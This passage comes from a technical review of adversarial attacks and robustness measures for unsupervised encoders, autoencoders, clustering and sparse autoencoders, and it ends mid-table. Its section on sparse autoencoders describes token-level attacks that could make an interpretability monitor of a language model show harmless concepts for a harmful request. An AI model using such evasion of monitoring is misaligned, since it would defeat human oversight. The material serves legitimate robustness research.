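$$\bar{L}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^N -\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_i)\cdot f(\kappa(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^N \exp\big(f(x_j)\cdot f(\kappa(x_i))/\tau\big)}$$

Every image appears in the denominator of every other image's loss. Changing one image can therefore raise its own loss, by moving it away from its partner, and its neighbours' losses, by moving it towards their partners. So the adversarial version of an image depends on which other images are in the batch.

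Petrov and Kwiatkowska show that many earlier attacks are special cases of these formulas. U-PGD with the KL divergence gives an attack based on virtual adversarial training, and U-PGD with the Wasserstein distance (the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another) gives a 2020 attack on variational autoencoders. FGSM is also a special case, in which $f$ is a classifier and the loss is the classification loss. A plain distance has the advantage of working with any differentiable encoder. To attack the contrastive loss, the attacker must also choose the image transformations, the other images and $\tau$, and the loss may not suit a model trained in another way.

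### Which models have researchers attacked?

Mohus and Li searched for work on attacks against unsupervised models and kept 86 papers. Most concern autoencoders, clustering or generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce new data from random noise. Three papers cover super-resolution networks, which enlarge images.

| Model | Papers | Share covering adversarial examples | Other attacks covered |
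|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 42 | 10% | Mostly privacy attacks |
| Autoencoders | 25 | 60% | Privacy attacks, poisoned training data |
| Clustering | 10 | 10% | Poisoned training data, evasion |
| Super-resolution | 3 | 100% | None |

GANs received the most attention, but mainly because an attacker may be able to work out which examples they were trained on. Only about four of the 42 papers deal with adversarial examples. The figure for clustering is probably too low because the review counts "evasion" attacks separately, even though these attacks also alter a data point to hide it in an existing cluster.

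The review has no category for contrastive encoders. Its search string contained "autoencoder", "GAN" and "clustering" but neither "self-supervised" nor "contrastive", and the last search was in August 2022. Their absence is therefore better evidence of the search's limits than of a lack of research. Clustering and super-resolution do seem to have received little study, since their names or close variants were in the string or turned up through references.

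### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a latent code, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that code. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a normal distribution over codes, and the decoder receives a random sample from it. An attack can aim at either the code or the reconstruction.

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, cover both with a pair of formulas. With $g$ for the part of the model under attack and $\Delta$ for a measure of difference, they are

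$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Delta\big[g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Delta\big[g(x+\delta),\,g(x_t)\big]$$

They call the first attack unsupervised and the second supervised. The second needs a target image $x_t$ but no class label, so both are label-free.

The first experiments suggested that autoencoders are hard to fool. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to make an autoencoder rebuild a completely different image. Matching the reconstruction to the target directly only made it blurry, so they matched the latent codes:

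$$\min_\delta\; \Delta(z_{\text{adv}}, z_t) + C\|\delta\|$$

The constant $C$ determines how heavily distortion of the input is penalized. For VAEs, $\Delta$ was the KL divergence between the two distributions of codes. If these have the same variances $\sigma_k^2$, the divergence is half the sum of $(\mu_k - \mu_k')^2/\sigma_k^2$, where $\mu_k$ and $\mu_k'$ are their means. A shift of a given size in the mean therefore increases the divergence most in the dimensions where the encoder's variance is smallest.

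The experiments covered 25 pairs of images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographed house numbers (SVHN), with 100 values of $C$ per pair. Distortions as small as those that fool a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. Getting closer to the target required a roughly proportional increase in distortion, until the code matched the target's and more distortion brought no further gain. In some hand-picked examples, the attacked image still resembled the original while its reconstruction approached the target.

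Classifiers had seemed to behave differently, with the probability of the wrong class jumping suddenly at some level of distortion. Tabacof and colleagues found that the logits behind those probabilities also changed in proportion to the distortion. In a two-class model, raising a logit from −6 to −2 raises the probability from 0.2% to 12%, and raising it by another 4, to 2, raises the probability to 88%. Part of the apparent difference from autoencoders therefore comes from how classifiers convert logits into probabilities. Autoencoders don't have this final step, or a threshold at which the output switches from one answer to another.

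Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success with attacks on the output. They compared three methods:

- training a classifier on the latent codes and attacking that, which requires some labels;
- matching the reconstruction to that of a target image, using the VAE's own loss;
- matching the latent code to the target's.

They found the second method very successful, although it resembles the one that produced only blur for Tabacof and colleagues. The attack using the classifier tended to give poorer reconstructions, because the classifier was sometimes confidently wrong about codes unlike those in its training data. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the latent attack was the most effective of the three, and the attack on the VAE's loss was the slowest because it must build a reconstruction at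 every step. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) still described the latent attack as the best in the literature.

Kos and colleagues also describe who could be harmed. Suppose two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of images. An attacker gives the sender a picture of a kitten, and the sender passes on its code. The receiver's decoder then produces a different picture, perhaps one asking the receiver to send money to the attacker's account. A surveillance system that stores compressed video faces the same risk. Whether the attack succeeds depends on what the receiver sees, and for a single image the attacker can check this by looking at the decoded picture.

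An attacker with access to an autoencoder's latent code can change the code directly instead of altering the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (2023) studies small changes to the code that spoil the decoder's output. Mohus and Li note that attacks on the code suit systems that transmit codes physically, while attacks on the input suit systems that run the whole autoencoder in one step, for example to remove noise.

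Some people use these attacks to protect their pictures. PhotoGuard, MIST and Glaze add perturbations to pictures to stop others from editing them with image generators without permission. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trains a more robust VAE for such generators and tests it against all three tools. A VAE that resists these perturbations would leave the pictures' owners less protected.

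### Are autoencoders as robust as they looked?

More recent work suggests that the standard attacks were often too weak. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to layers that shrink their input almost to nothing in some directions. The gradient shrinks too as it passes back through these layers to the pixels, and the attack stalls, which is an unintended form of gradient masking.

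Their attack, GRILL, multiplies the change in the reconstruction, $D_{\text{out}}$, by the sum of the changes $D_k$ at the intermediate layers. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\Big(D_{\text{out}}\sum_k D_k\Big) = \Big(\sum_k D_k\Big)\nabla D_{\text{out}} + D_{\text{out}}\sum_k \nabla D_k$$

If the gradient of $D_{\text{out}}$ vanishes, the second term can still direct the attack, because gradients from the early layers pass through fewer harmful layers. Both factors are zero at the clean image, so GRILL has to start from a little random noise. When Ramanaik and colleagues removed $D_{\text{out}}$ from the objective and kept only the sum over layers, the attack became weaker.

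Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders with universal attacks, which use a single perturbation for all images, and measured how much the reconstructions changed. They repeated the test with a defence from Kuzina and colleagues. The defence moves the attacked image's code, in random steps, towards codes from which the decoder would be likely to produce that image. Because the attacked image still looks like the original, the corrected code tends to end up closer to the original's code. Kuzina and colleagues had assumed that the attacker had no access to this step, but Ramanaik and colleagues built it into their attack.

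| Autoencoder | Extra distortion from GRILL, no defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | about none | up to 78% |
| MAE | about none | none |

GRILL's gains are measured against older attacks on the code or the reconstruction. Without a defence, the gains were largest for NVAE, where Ramanaik and colleagues found near-zero directions in many layers. Of the three models with milder problems, only TC-VAE showed a gain in this setting. This pattern fits their explanation, although the gain on TC-VAE suggests that GRILL also helps in some other way.

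The results don't contradict those of Tabacof and colleagues, who tried to produce a chosen image, which is harder than causing any large change. The perturbation budgets also differ widely. For DiffAE they ranged from 0.21 to 0.30, several times the 8/255 (about 0.03) usual for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

### Clustering

A clustering algorithm may have no gradient to follow, and its cluster numbers are arbitrary, so "cluster 1" in one run may be "cluster 2" in the next. *Strong Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Unsupervised Machine Learning Models* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019) presents an attack that works despite both problems. The attacker needs only the data and a way to see how the algorithm groups it, and doesn't have to know which algorithm it is.

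The attacker first picks two clusters and selects the few points in one that lie closest to the centre of the other. A genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the best candidates it has found, then looks for noise to add to these points, working through a few features at a time. It favours noise that is small but changes the grouping a lot. The change is

$$\Delta_{\text{clusters}} = \|YY^T - Y'Y'^T\|_F$$

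where $Y$ has a row for each point and a column for each cluster, with a 1 marking the point's cluster, and $Y'$ is the same table after the attack. Each entry of $YY^T$ records whether two points share a cluster, so renumbering the clusters has no effect. The measure is the square root of the number of entries that change.

Chhabra and colleagues attacked 50 of 5,000 artificial points in two clusters, and the measure came to 730.87. If $m$ points change cluster, the measure equals $\sqrt{2m(5000-m)}$, which gives 730.87 when $m$ is 54. So four unaltered points also changed cluster. This can happen because the clustering algorithm runs again on the altered data and may draw its boundary in a new place. A trained classifier treats each input separately, so altering some inputs can't change its output for the others.

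The main experiment by Chhabra and colleagues used 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits and four clustering algorithms. They took only the 1s and 4s and altered five images for each algorithm, and all 20 ended up in the wrong cluster. They then made 25 altered images per algorithm and tried them on the other three, and every algorithm put every image in the wrong cluster.

The attack got that perfect score with a noise limit of 40, which hardly restricted it because the pixel values run only from 0 to 16. Chhabra and colleagues describe the test as a worst case and expect less transfer under a tighter limit. They say the altered images would not deceive a person, but don't report testing this with people. They used the digit labels to choose the images, although the attack itself doesn't use them.

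A clustering model fails when it puts a point in the wrong group, which matters most when the groups guide a decision. For example, security analysts cluster malware, and a malware author could benefit from having a new program put in the wrong group.

### Sparse autoencoders inside language models

Researchers also use autoencoders to study language models. A language model turns text into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector, the hidden state, at each layer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this vector as a much longer one, in which most entries are zero:

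$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $\phi$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The autoencoder learns without labels to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Researchers then look at which texts activate each entry of $z$, called a latent, and give the latent a name such as "sports" or "legal language".

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) studied how easily an attacker can change these concepts. The attacker could replace one token or add one at the end. They measured success by the overlap between the $k$ most active latents before and after the attack, or by whether a chosen latent switched on or off.

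Neither measure has a useful gradient, so the attack uses gradients of a smooth substitute, such as the cosine similarity between activations before $\phi$, to find promising tokens. It then tries a batch of them and keeps the one that scores best on the real measure. The attack adapts greedy coordinate gradient, a method for finding prompts that make language models produce harmful text.

Li and colleagues attacked autoencoders trained on the language models Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. In their main results, on Gemma2-9B with prompts of 10 to 20 tokens, changing one token reduced the overlap with the original concepts to roughly 20–30%. A targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. The attacks could switch more than 60% of the selected latents, and about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. They consistently failed to switch on the latents least active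 for a text, probably because many of those never activate.

Limiting an attack to one token preserves meaning less reliably than limiting it to small pixel changes, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Li and colleagues assume that the change in meaning is roughly proportional to the number of edited tokens. To check that the language model still represented the original topic, they trained linear probes on its hidden states to detect, for example, whether a prompt was harmful. The attack raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that the failure comes mainly from the sparse autoencoder, but the probes test only one broad property per dataset, and finer changes in meaning could account for some of the lost overlap. Training the probes also required labels, although the attack itself did not.

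Attacks on sparse autoencoders matter most to people who want to use them to monitor language models. An attacker could word a harmful request so that the monitor shows harmless concepts while the model still processes the request as the attacker intended.

Some of the instability appears without an attacker. When Li and colleagues had another language model replace one word with a synonym, the overlap fell to between 66% and 73%. However, none of the individual latents they tracked switched on or off, so a monitor for a few chosen concepts may still work under ordinary rewording but fail against a deliberate attack.

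## How is an attack on an encoder scored when there is no right answer?

Without a threshold for success, an untargeted attack can be scored by how far it moves the embedding, but these distances can't be compared between encoders because each encoder has its own scale. If a developer multiplies all of an encoder's embeddings by ten, every distance grows tenfold, yet a linear classifier built on them gives the same outputs if its weights are divided by ten.

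*Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) uses the cosine similarity between clean and attacked embeddings, which ignores scale, as a sign of stability. This measure is misleading when all of an encoder's embeddings point in roughly the same direction. Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. After a weak untargeted attack, the embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, which looks very stable. After an equally weak targeted attack, the embedding's similarity to that of an unrelated target image was also 0.99, although the Euclidean distance between them was still 81% of what it had been before the attack.

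Similarity scores also fail to rank encoders. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, pushed images towards the embedding of a chosen class name in six encoders of the CLIP type, then checked whether a separate, supervised classifier saw that class in the result. At a budget of 64/255, ordinary CLIP reached a similarity of 0.49 with the target, but the classifier put the target among its top five classes for only 1% of images. For TeCoA, an adversarially trained CLIP, the figures were 0.32 and 29%. Across the six encoders, similarity and the classifier's evidence were essentially uncorrelated (0.03). Within a single robust encoder the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.51, so the score has some use there. (The classifier shows whether the image has gained recognisable features of the target. A system built on the attacked encoder could be fooled without them.)

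An attack can also be scored by the damage it does on real tasks. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) disrupt an encoder's features without reference to any task, then measure the effect on several downstream tasks. The scores cover only the tasks they tested.

### Comparing distances within one encoder

Petrov and Kwiatkowska compare each distance with other distances in the same encoder, so the scale cancels out. Their universal quantile is the share of pairs of different images that lie no further apart than the attack moved the embedding:

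$$q = \mathbb{P}_{x',x''}\big[d(f(x'),f(x'')) \le d(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x))\big]$$

For a targeted attack on $x_i$ towards $x_j$, the relative quantile (really a ratio) is the share of the original distance that remains:

$$\frac{d(f(x_i^{\to j}),\,f(x_j))}{d(f(x_i),\,f(x_j))}$$

Neither measure allows for crowding. A short movement matters more where embeddings lie close together, so they also define the breakaway risk, the probability that the attacked image ends up closer to a random other image than to its own original:

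$$\mathbb{P}_{x,x'}\big[d(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x')) < d(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x))\big]$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the permitted alteration that moves the embedding furthest. Nearest-neighbour accuracy, a stricter measure, is the share of attacked images for which no other image in the dataset is closer than the original.

The overlap risk concerns two images attacked towards each other:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[d(f(x_i),f(x_j^{\to i})) < d(f(x_i),f(x_i^{\to j}))\big]$$

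Overlap occurs when the encoder $f$ places the altered $x_j$ closer to the clean $x_i$ than it places the altered $x_i$. The adversarial margin takes the distance from the clean $x_i$ to the altered $x_j$, subtracts the distance from the clean $x_i$ to the altered $x_i$, and divides the result by the distance between the two clean inputs, $d(f(x_i),f(x_j))$. A negative margin therefore means overlap.

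Suppose three images have embeddings at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and an untargeted attack moves the first to 0.6. It is now 0.6 from its original, 0.4 from the second image and 2.4 from the third. One of the two other images is closer than the original, so the breakaway risk for this image is 1/2, and its nearest neighbour is the wrong image. If attacks on the other two images leave each closest to its own original, the breakaway risk over all six ordered pairs is 1/6 and nearest-neighbour accuracy is 2/3. The universal quantile of the first image's movement is still zero, because 0.6 is smaller than all the distances between the original images, which are 1, 2 and 3.

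Now suppose a targeted attack on the first image towards the second also reaches 0.6, and the reverse attack moves the second image from 1 to 0.5. The relative quantile of the first attack is 40%. The two images overlap, with a margin of (0.5 − 0.6)/1 = −0.1.

The example also shows a weakness in the definition of breakaway risk. If the attacker could move the first embedding to either 0.6 or −0.7, the risk would be measured at −0.7, because that is the longer movement. No other image lies in that direction, so the risk for this image would be zero even though the attacker could have made it look like its neighbour.

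All these estimates depend on gradient attacks, which gradient masking can defeat. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore add a certificate from Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*. The method encodes many noisy copies of an image, finds the smallest ball that holds at least half of the embeddings, and outputs its centre. Let $R$ be the radius of a ball around the clean image's centre that still holds more than half of the noisy embeddings after any permitted alteration. The altered image's own smallest ball then has a radius of at most $R$. The two balls must overlap, since together they hold more than the whole, so their centres are at most $2R$ apart. The guarantee covers the smoothed encoder, and because it rests on random samples it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Petrov and Kwiatkowska convert the certified radius into a universal quantile to compare encoders.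 (Their tables also list an "average certified radius", but that figure comes from a linear probe trained with labels.)

### No encoder wins on every measure

In their main experiments, Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested six self-supervised encoders built on the standard image network ResNet-50, along with a supervised ResNet-50 with its last layer removed. They used U-PGD to attack 1,000 images from PASS, a collection of photographs without people, at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 (about 13/255 and 26/255). They calculated the reference distances from all pairs of 10,000 images.

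They also ran the impersonation attack on photographs of cats and dogs, in both directions, and counted how often it fooled a linear probe that the attack did not use.

The quantiles in the table are medians at the 0.05 budget. Higher values are better for the relative quantile and the margin, and worse for the other measures.

| Encoder | Universal quantile, 5 steps | Relative quantile, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Median margin | Impersonation, 50 steps |
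|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 98.7% | 27.4% | 0.120% | 92.5% | −18.6% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 37.6% | 0.190% | 39.7% | 4.1% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 44.3% | 0.414% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 91.0% |
| SimCLRv2 | 43.7% | 36.4% | 0.039% | 45.6% | 1.2% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 72.6% | 28.1% | 0.146% | 40.7% | 1.6% | 80.6% |
| MoCo with meaningless extra negatives | 46.8% | 22.2% | 0.211% | 93.5% | −27.2% | 85.6% |
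| MoCo v2 | 65.1% | 20.5% | 0.254% | 91.8% | −16.5% | 76.4% |

AMDIM's breakaway risk was about 10.5 times SimCLR's, but its overlap risk was 2.7 times lower than MoCo v2's. Choosing an encoder by breakaway risk would therefore lead to a different choice than choosing by overlap risk.

Even the choice of distance can change how encoders rank. After five steps of the targeted attack, AMDIM had the best relative quantile of the seven encoders by Euclidean distance (80.8%) but the worst by the largest difference in any single coordinate (62.0%).

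A small breakaway risk can still mean that many images are closer to the attacked embedding than its own original is, because the risk is an average over a very large number of other images. MoCo v2's risk of 0.254% means that about 25 in every 10,000 other photographs were closer. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was therefore close to zero for all seven encoders, with a maximum of 0.1%.

The attack settings make the quantiles less informative. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 0.001, so a five-step attack could move it only 0.005 from its random starting point and was mostly random noise. MoCo v2 appeared more robust at the larger budget, with a relative quantile of 68.7% against 65.6%, which can't be true under the strongest possible attack. After 50 steps, the universal quantile was 99.9% for every encoder in the table, so it could no longer distinguish them.

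The relative quantile also failed to predict impersonation. AMDIM's embeddings stayed farthest from their targets after 50 steps, yet AMDIM was fooled most often in the impersonation test, while MoCo v2's embeddings ended closest to their targets and it was fooled least often. Seven encoders are too few to establish a rule, and MoCo v3, a later transformer-based model, did not fit this pattern, with a low relative quantile and a high impersonation rate. The two tests also used different images. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call for measures that better predict robustness on downstream tasks.

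### The measures before and after adversarial training

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MoCo v2 for ten more passes through ImageNet with attacked images added. One version used targeted U-PGD, one used untargeted U-PGD, and one used attacks on MoCo's contrastive loss.

| Measure | MoCo v2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.049% | 0.001% | 0.000% |
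| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0% | 17.0% | 35.6% | 64.4% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median margin | −16.5% | 61.5% | 67.5% | 76.0% |
| Linear-probe accuracy, clean images | 67.4% | 60.2% | 59.9% | 57.2% |

All the label-free measures improved, but accuracy fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The overlap risk of zero was measured with attacks of only ten small steps, so a stronger attack might still find overlap.

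Checks with labels gave more mixed results. At a Euclidean radius of 0.935, adversarial training tripled certified accuracy, the share of images for which a smoothed classifier is right and provably stays right within that radius. After a few attack steps (five according to the text, three according to the tables), the impersonation rate was 34% for the original encoder and 15% to 19% for the retrained encoders. After 50 steps, it was 76% for the original and 72% to 76% for the retrained encoders, but the attacks on the retrained encoders left stronger distortions, which a person could notice.

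Judged by overlap risk alone, the same training helped MoCo v3, but two other measures got worse. Overlap risk fell from 63% to between 4% and 10%, while breakaway risk rose from 0.230% to as much as 0.406% and the impersonation rate after ten attack steps rose from 52% to at least 75%.

### Must an altered image stay closest to its original?

Breakaway risk and nearest-neighbour accuracy rely on what Petrov and Kwiatkowska call the self-similarity assumption. They assume that an altered image should remain closer to the original than to any other image, however similar, because it looks the same as the original. They argue that very similar pairs are rare in a diverse dataset, and that nobody can define "too similar" without assuming something about the downstream task.

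The assumption is less reliable when a dataset contains near-copies. If a photograph and its recompressed version differ by less than the budget, the attacker can turn one into the other exactly. The measures count this as a failure, although the encoder has treated both pictures correctly. One such copy barely changes the breakaway risk, which averages over all other images, but it is enough to make an image fail the nearest-neighbour test.

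The assumption is also stronger than many tasks need. An encoder that places all images of dogs close together works well for classifying animals, and an attack that moves one dog image past another doesn't harm that classification. Petrov and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that their requirement is stronger than robust classification. It is about right for a system that searches for the source of a particular photograph.

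The assumption, like copying a label, is safe only at a small budget. At a budget of 0.10, which is more than six times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, some attacked images for the retrained MoCo v2 showed features of the target animal. An encoder that moves such an image towards the target may be correctly representing what the image now shows.

### Certificates for contrastive encoders

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, ask an easier question, and answer it without running an attack. Given an image $x^+$ and a different image $x^-$, can any permitted alteration $x'$ of $x^+$ become more similar to $x^-$ than to $x^+$? With cosine similarity, the altered image is safe if

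$$\left(\frac{f(x^+)}{\|f(x^+)\|}-\frac{f(x^-)}{\|f(x^-)\|}\right)\cdot f(x') > 0$$

Once the two images are chosen, the bracket is a fixed vector, so the expression is the encoder followed by one linear layer. This is a two-class classifier with the classes "still $x^+$" and "now $x^-$", and existing verification software can compute a guaranteed lower bound on its output for all perturbations within the budget. The certified radius is the largest budget at which that bound stays positive, and a binary search finds it. Wang and Liu average the radius over many images and several negatives per image. They call the framework RVCL, and their longer treatment, *RVCL* (2023), adds a probabilistic version.

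Gradient masking can't produce a false certificate, but a verifier may fail to certify images that are robust. In one test on CIFAR-10, PGD failed on all 100 images, while the stronger of two verifiers certified 68% and the weaker 52%. The experiments used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, much smaller than publicly shared encoders.

For one encoder, about 90% of 500 CIFAR-10 images had a certified radius, averaged over random negatives, between 0.044 and 0.093 (roughly 11/255 to 24/255). Averaging this way makes the test lenient, because a random negative usually looks very different from the original, and the few similar ones, which an attacker would choose, hardly affect the average. Some random negatives will also belong to the same class as the original, and confusing those two images may do no harm.

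Wang and Liu also derive that an encoder's true robust radius is at least as large as that of a downstream classifier built on it. A small radius for the encoder therefore means a small radius for the classifier, but the classifier's radius can be small even when the encoder's is large. This result is weaker than the certificates themselves because it relies on a statistical model of the distances between embeddings. In the experiments, the average certified radius was larger for the encoder than for the classifier, and both grew when the encoder was adversarially trained with larger budgets.

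A newer score applies to large encoders. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an image and measure how well the embedding keeps its direction:

$$\hat{S}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos(f(x+\eta),f(x))\big]\Big)$$

If the encoder's output is replaced by its average over noisy copies, this score guarantees a minimum cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings. The similarity stays at or above 0.5 for every alteration with a Euclidean length of up to

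$$R = \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}(x))-\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and an average cosine of 0.8 under noise, $\hat{S}$ is 0.9 and $R$ is 0.30.

The average radius for CLIP at that noise level was 0.101, and it rose to 0.455 after Xia and colleagues added modules that remove noise and stabilize the embedding. Both radii are small compared with a budget of 4/255 per pixel value, which allows a change with a Euclidean length of about 6.1 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

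Tests with actual attacks gave much higher figures, which varied widely with the attack. At a length of 8, 80% of images kept a similarity above 0.5 under PGD, but only 5% did under a stronger version that adapts its step size.

A similarity of 0.5 may also be far too low to protect a task. Xia and colleagues work out what image-to-text retrieval requires. If the clean image has similarity $a_1$ with its best caption and $a_2$ with a rival, and the captions have similarity $\rho$ with each other, the best caption is certain to stay ahead of that rival only if the image embedding keeps a similarity above

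$$\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_1-a_2)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.997.

### An encoder that maps everything to one point

An encoder that gives every image the same embedding is useless, but it resists every attack because no perturbation can move its output. The distance between any two of its embeddings is zero and their cosine similarity is 1, so its scores can be worked out from their definitions.

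| Measure | Score of the constant encoder | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0 | Perfect |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 100% | Perfect |
| Overlap risk | 0 | Perfect |
| Universal quantile | 100% | Worst possible |
| Relative quantile and adversarial margin | 0/0 | Undefined |
| Center-smoothing radius | 0, or 100% as a quantile | Perfect or worst possible |
| Share of images certified by RVCL | 0% | Worst possible |
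| Gaussian robustness score $\hat{S}$ | 1 | Perfect |

Breakaway and overlap give perfect scores because their definitions use a strict inequality. Another image counts against the encoder only if it is strictly closer than the original, which is impossible when the distances are all zero. The universal quantile uses "no further apart than", so all pairs count. RVCL also uses a strict inequality, but the encoder has to satisfy it to pass.

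Complete collapse is easy to notice, but partial collapse is a more realistic worry. Suppose an encoder outputs a large fixed vector plus a tiny part that depends on the image. Shrinking the tiny part leaves every ratio of distances unchanged, so the measures of Petrov and Kwiatkowska do not change until the collapse is total, while the Gaussian score, which uses the cosine directly, rises steadily towards 1.

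An evaluation therefore needs several of these measures and a separate check that the embeddings are useful. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise combines the two in a bound, showing that a classifier's loss under attack is at most its loss on clean images plus a contrastive loss under attack. Only the clean loss needs class labels. Petrov and Kwiatkowska recommend reporting a linear probe's accuracy beside the label-free scores, both on ordinary images and on images with the fine detail filtered out. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a probe on the constant encoder would be right on about one image in a thousand. The probe also reveals a drop in accuracy that the other scores miss in the retrained MoCo v2, where the version with the best label-free results had the lowest accuracy.

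## Are attacks without labels as strong as attacks with them?

An attack that moves the embedding as far as possible may move it in a direction that doesn't affect the downstream prediction. Suppose an encoder maps an input $(a, b)$ to the embedding $(3a, b)$, and a linear probe classifies the input by the sign of the second coordinate. The attacker can move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. For an input with $b = 0.05$, the probe's original prediction is "positive", which is correct.

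The label-free attack uses its whole budget to change $a$, because the encoder triples any change there. This moves the embedding by 0.3 but leaves the probe's prediction the same. The label-dependent attack lowers $b$ by 0.1. This moves the embedding by only 0.1, but its second coordinate falls to −0.05 and the prediction changes.

Having the probe matters more here than having the label. An attacker with the probe can use the predicted label instead of the true one and will find the same perturbation. But an attacker who has never seen the probe can't tell which coordinate to change, even knowing that the right answer is "positive". Comparisons of attacks with and without labels therefore mostly measure how much it helps to know the downstream model.

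### From embedding movement to a probe's score

A large movement doesn't guarantee a changed answer, but a small one limits the damage. Let $D$ be the largest distance that any permitted change can move the embedding of $x$, and let the probe's score be $s(x) = v \cdot f(x) + c$. The constant $c$ cancels when the two scores are subtracted, and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

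$$|s(x+\delta) - s(x)| = |v \cdot (f(x+\delta) - f(x))| \le \|v\|\,\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| \le D\,\|v\|$$

If the clean score is further from zero than $D\|v\|$, no permitted change can change the predicted class. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each rival class, with $v$ as the difference between the weight vectors of the predicted class and the rival. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) proves two theorems of this kind, one for classification and one for various loss functions and tasks.

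In the example, $D$ is 0.3 and $v$ has length 1, so the bound guarantees safety only for inputs whose $b$ is more than 0.3 from zero, although all inputs more than 0.1 from zero are safe. The bound is loose because it allows for the longest movement pointing along $v$. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives an exact version for a linear encoder with matrix $W$, in which $\varepsilon\|W^T v\|$ replaces $D\|v\|$. This term is 0.1 here, but calculating it requires the probe's weights.

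An attack gives only a minimum for $D$, so it can't supply the value that the bound requires. If an attack moves the embedding by 0.05, $D$ is at least 0.05, but a better attack may move it much further. This happened when Xia and colleagues ran a stronger version of PGD on their protected CLIP.

A certificate does supply an upper limit. For Xia and colleagues' smoothed encoder, with the Gaussian robustness score $\hat{S}$ and noise level $\sigma$ described earlier, the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean embeddings is at least

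$$2\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat{S}(x)) - \varepsilon/\sigma\big) - 1$$

With $\hat{S} = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this certificate guarantees a similarity of 0.72 for perturbations of length 0.1, and only 0.8 even at $\varepsilon = 0$. It is valid but too weak to protect the retrieval task in the previous section, which needed a similarity of 0.997.

### Attacking DINOv2 with and without the task

Pulfer and colleagues made the most direct comparison on ordinary encoders. Their label-free attack uses PGD to minimise

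$$\cos\big(f(x') - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\big)$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding of a set of images. Subtracting $\mu$ deals with encoders whose embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. In their tests this mattered most for MAE, where it reduced the accuracy left after the attack from 9.2% to 6.2%. For three other encoders the gain was half a percentage point or less. (The algorithm as printed has no random start, so some small noise, perhaps only rounding error, must move it off the clean image, where the gradient is zero.)

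The attacks ran for 50 steps with image quality fixed at 40 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 2.55 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The main target was DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer that cuts an image into patches. It outputs a vector for each patch, called a patch token, and a class token that summarises the whole image.

Pulfer and colleagues froze the encoder and trained two linear heads on it, one to classify images and one to segment them by assigning a class to every pixel. They scored segmentation by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages over classes. The table gives the scores on the PascalVOC dataset for a small encoder (ViT-S) and a larger one (ViT-B).

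| Target of the attack | ViT-S accuracy | ViT-S mIoU | ViT-B accuracy | ViT-B mIoU |
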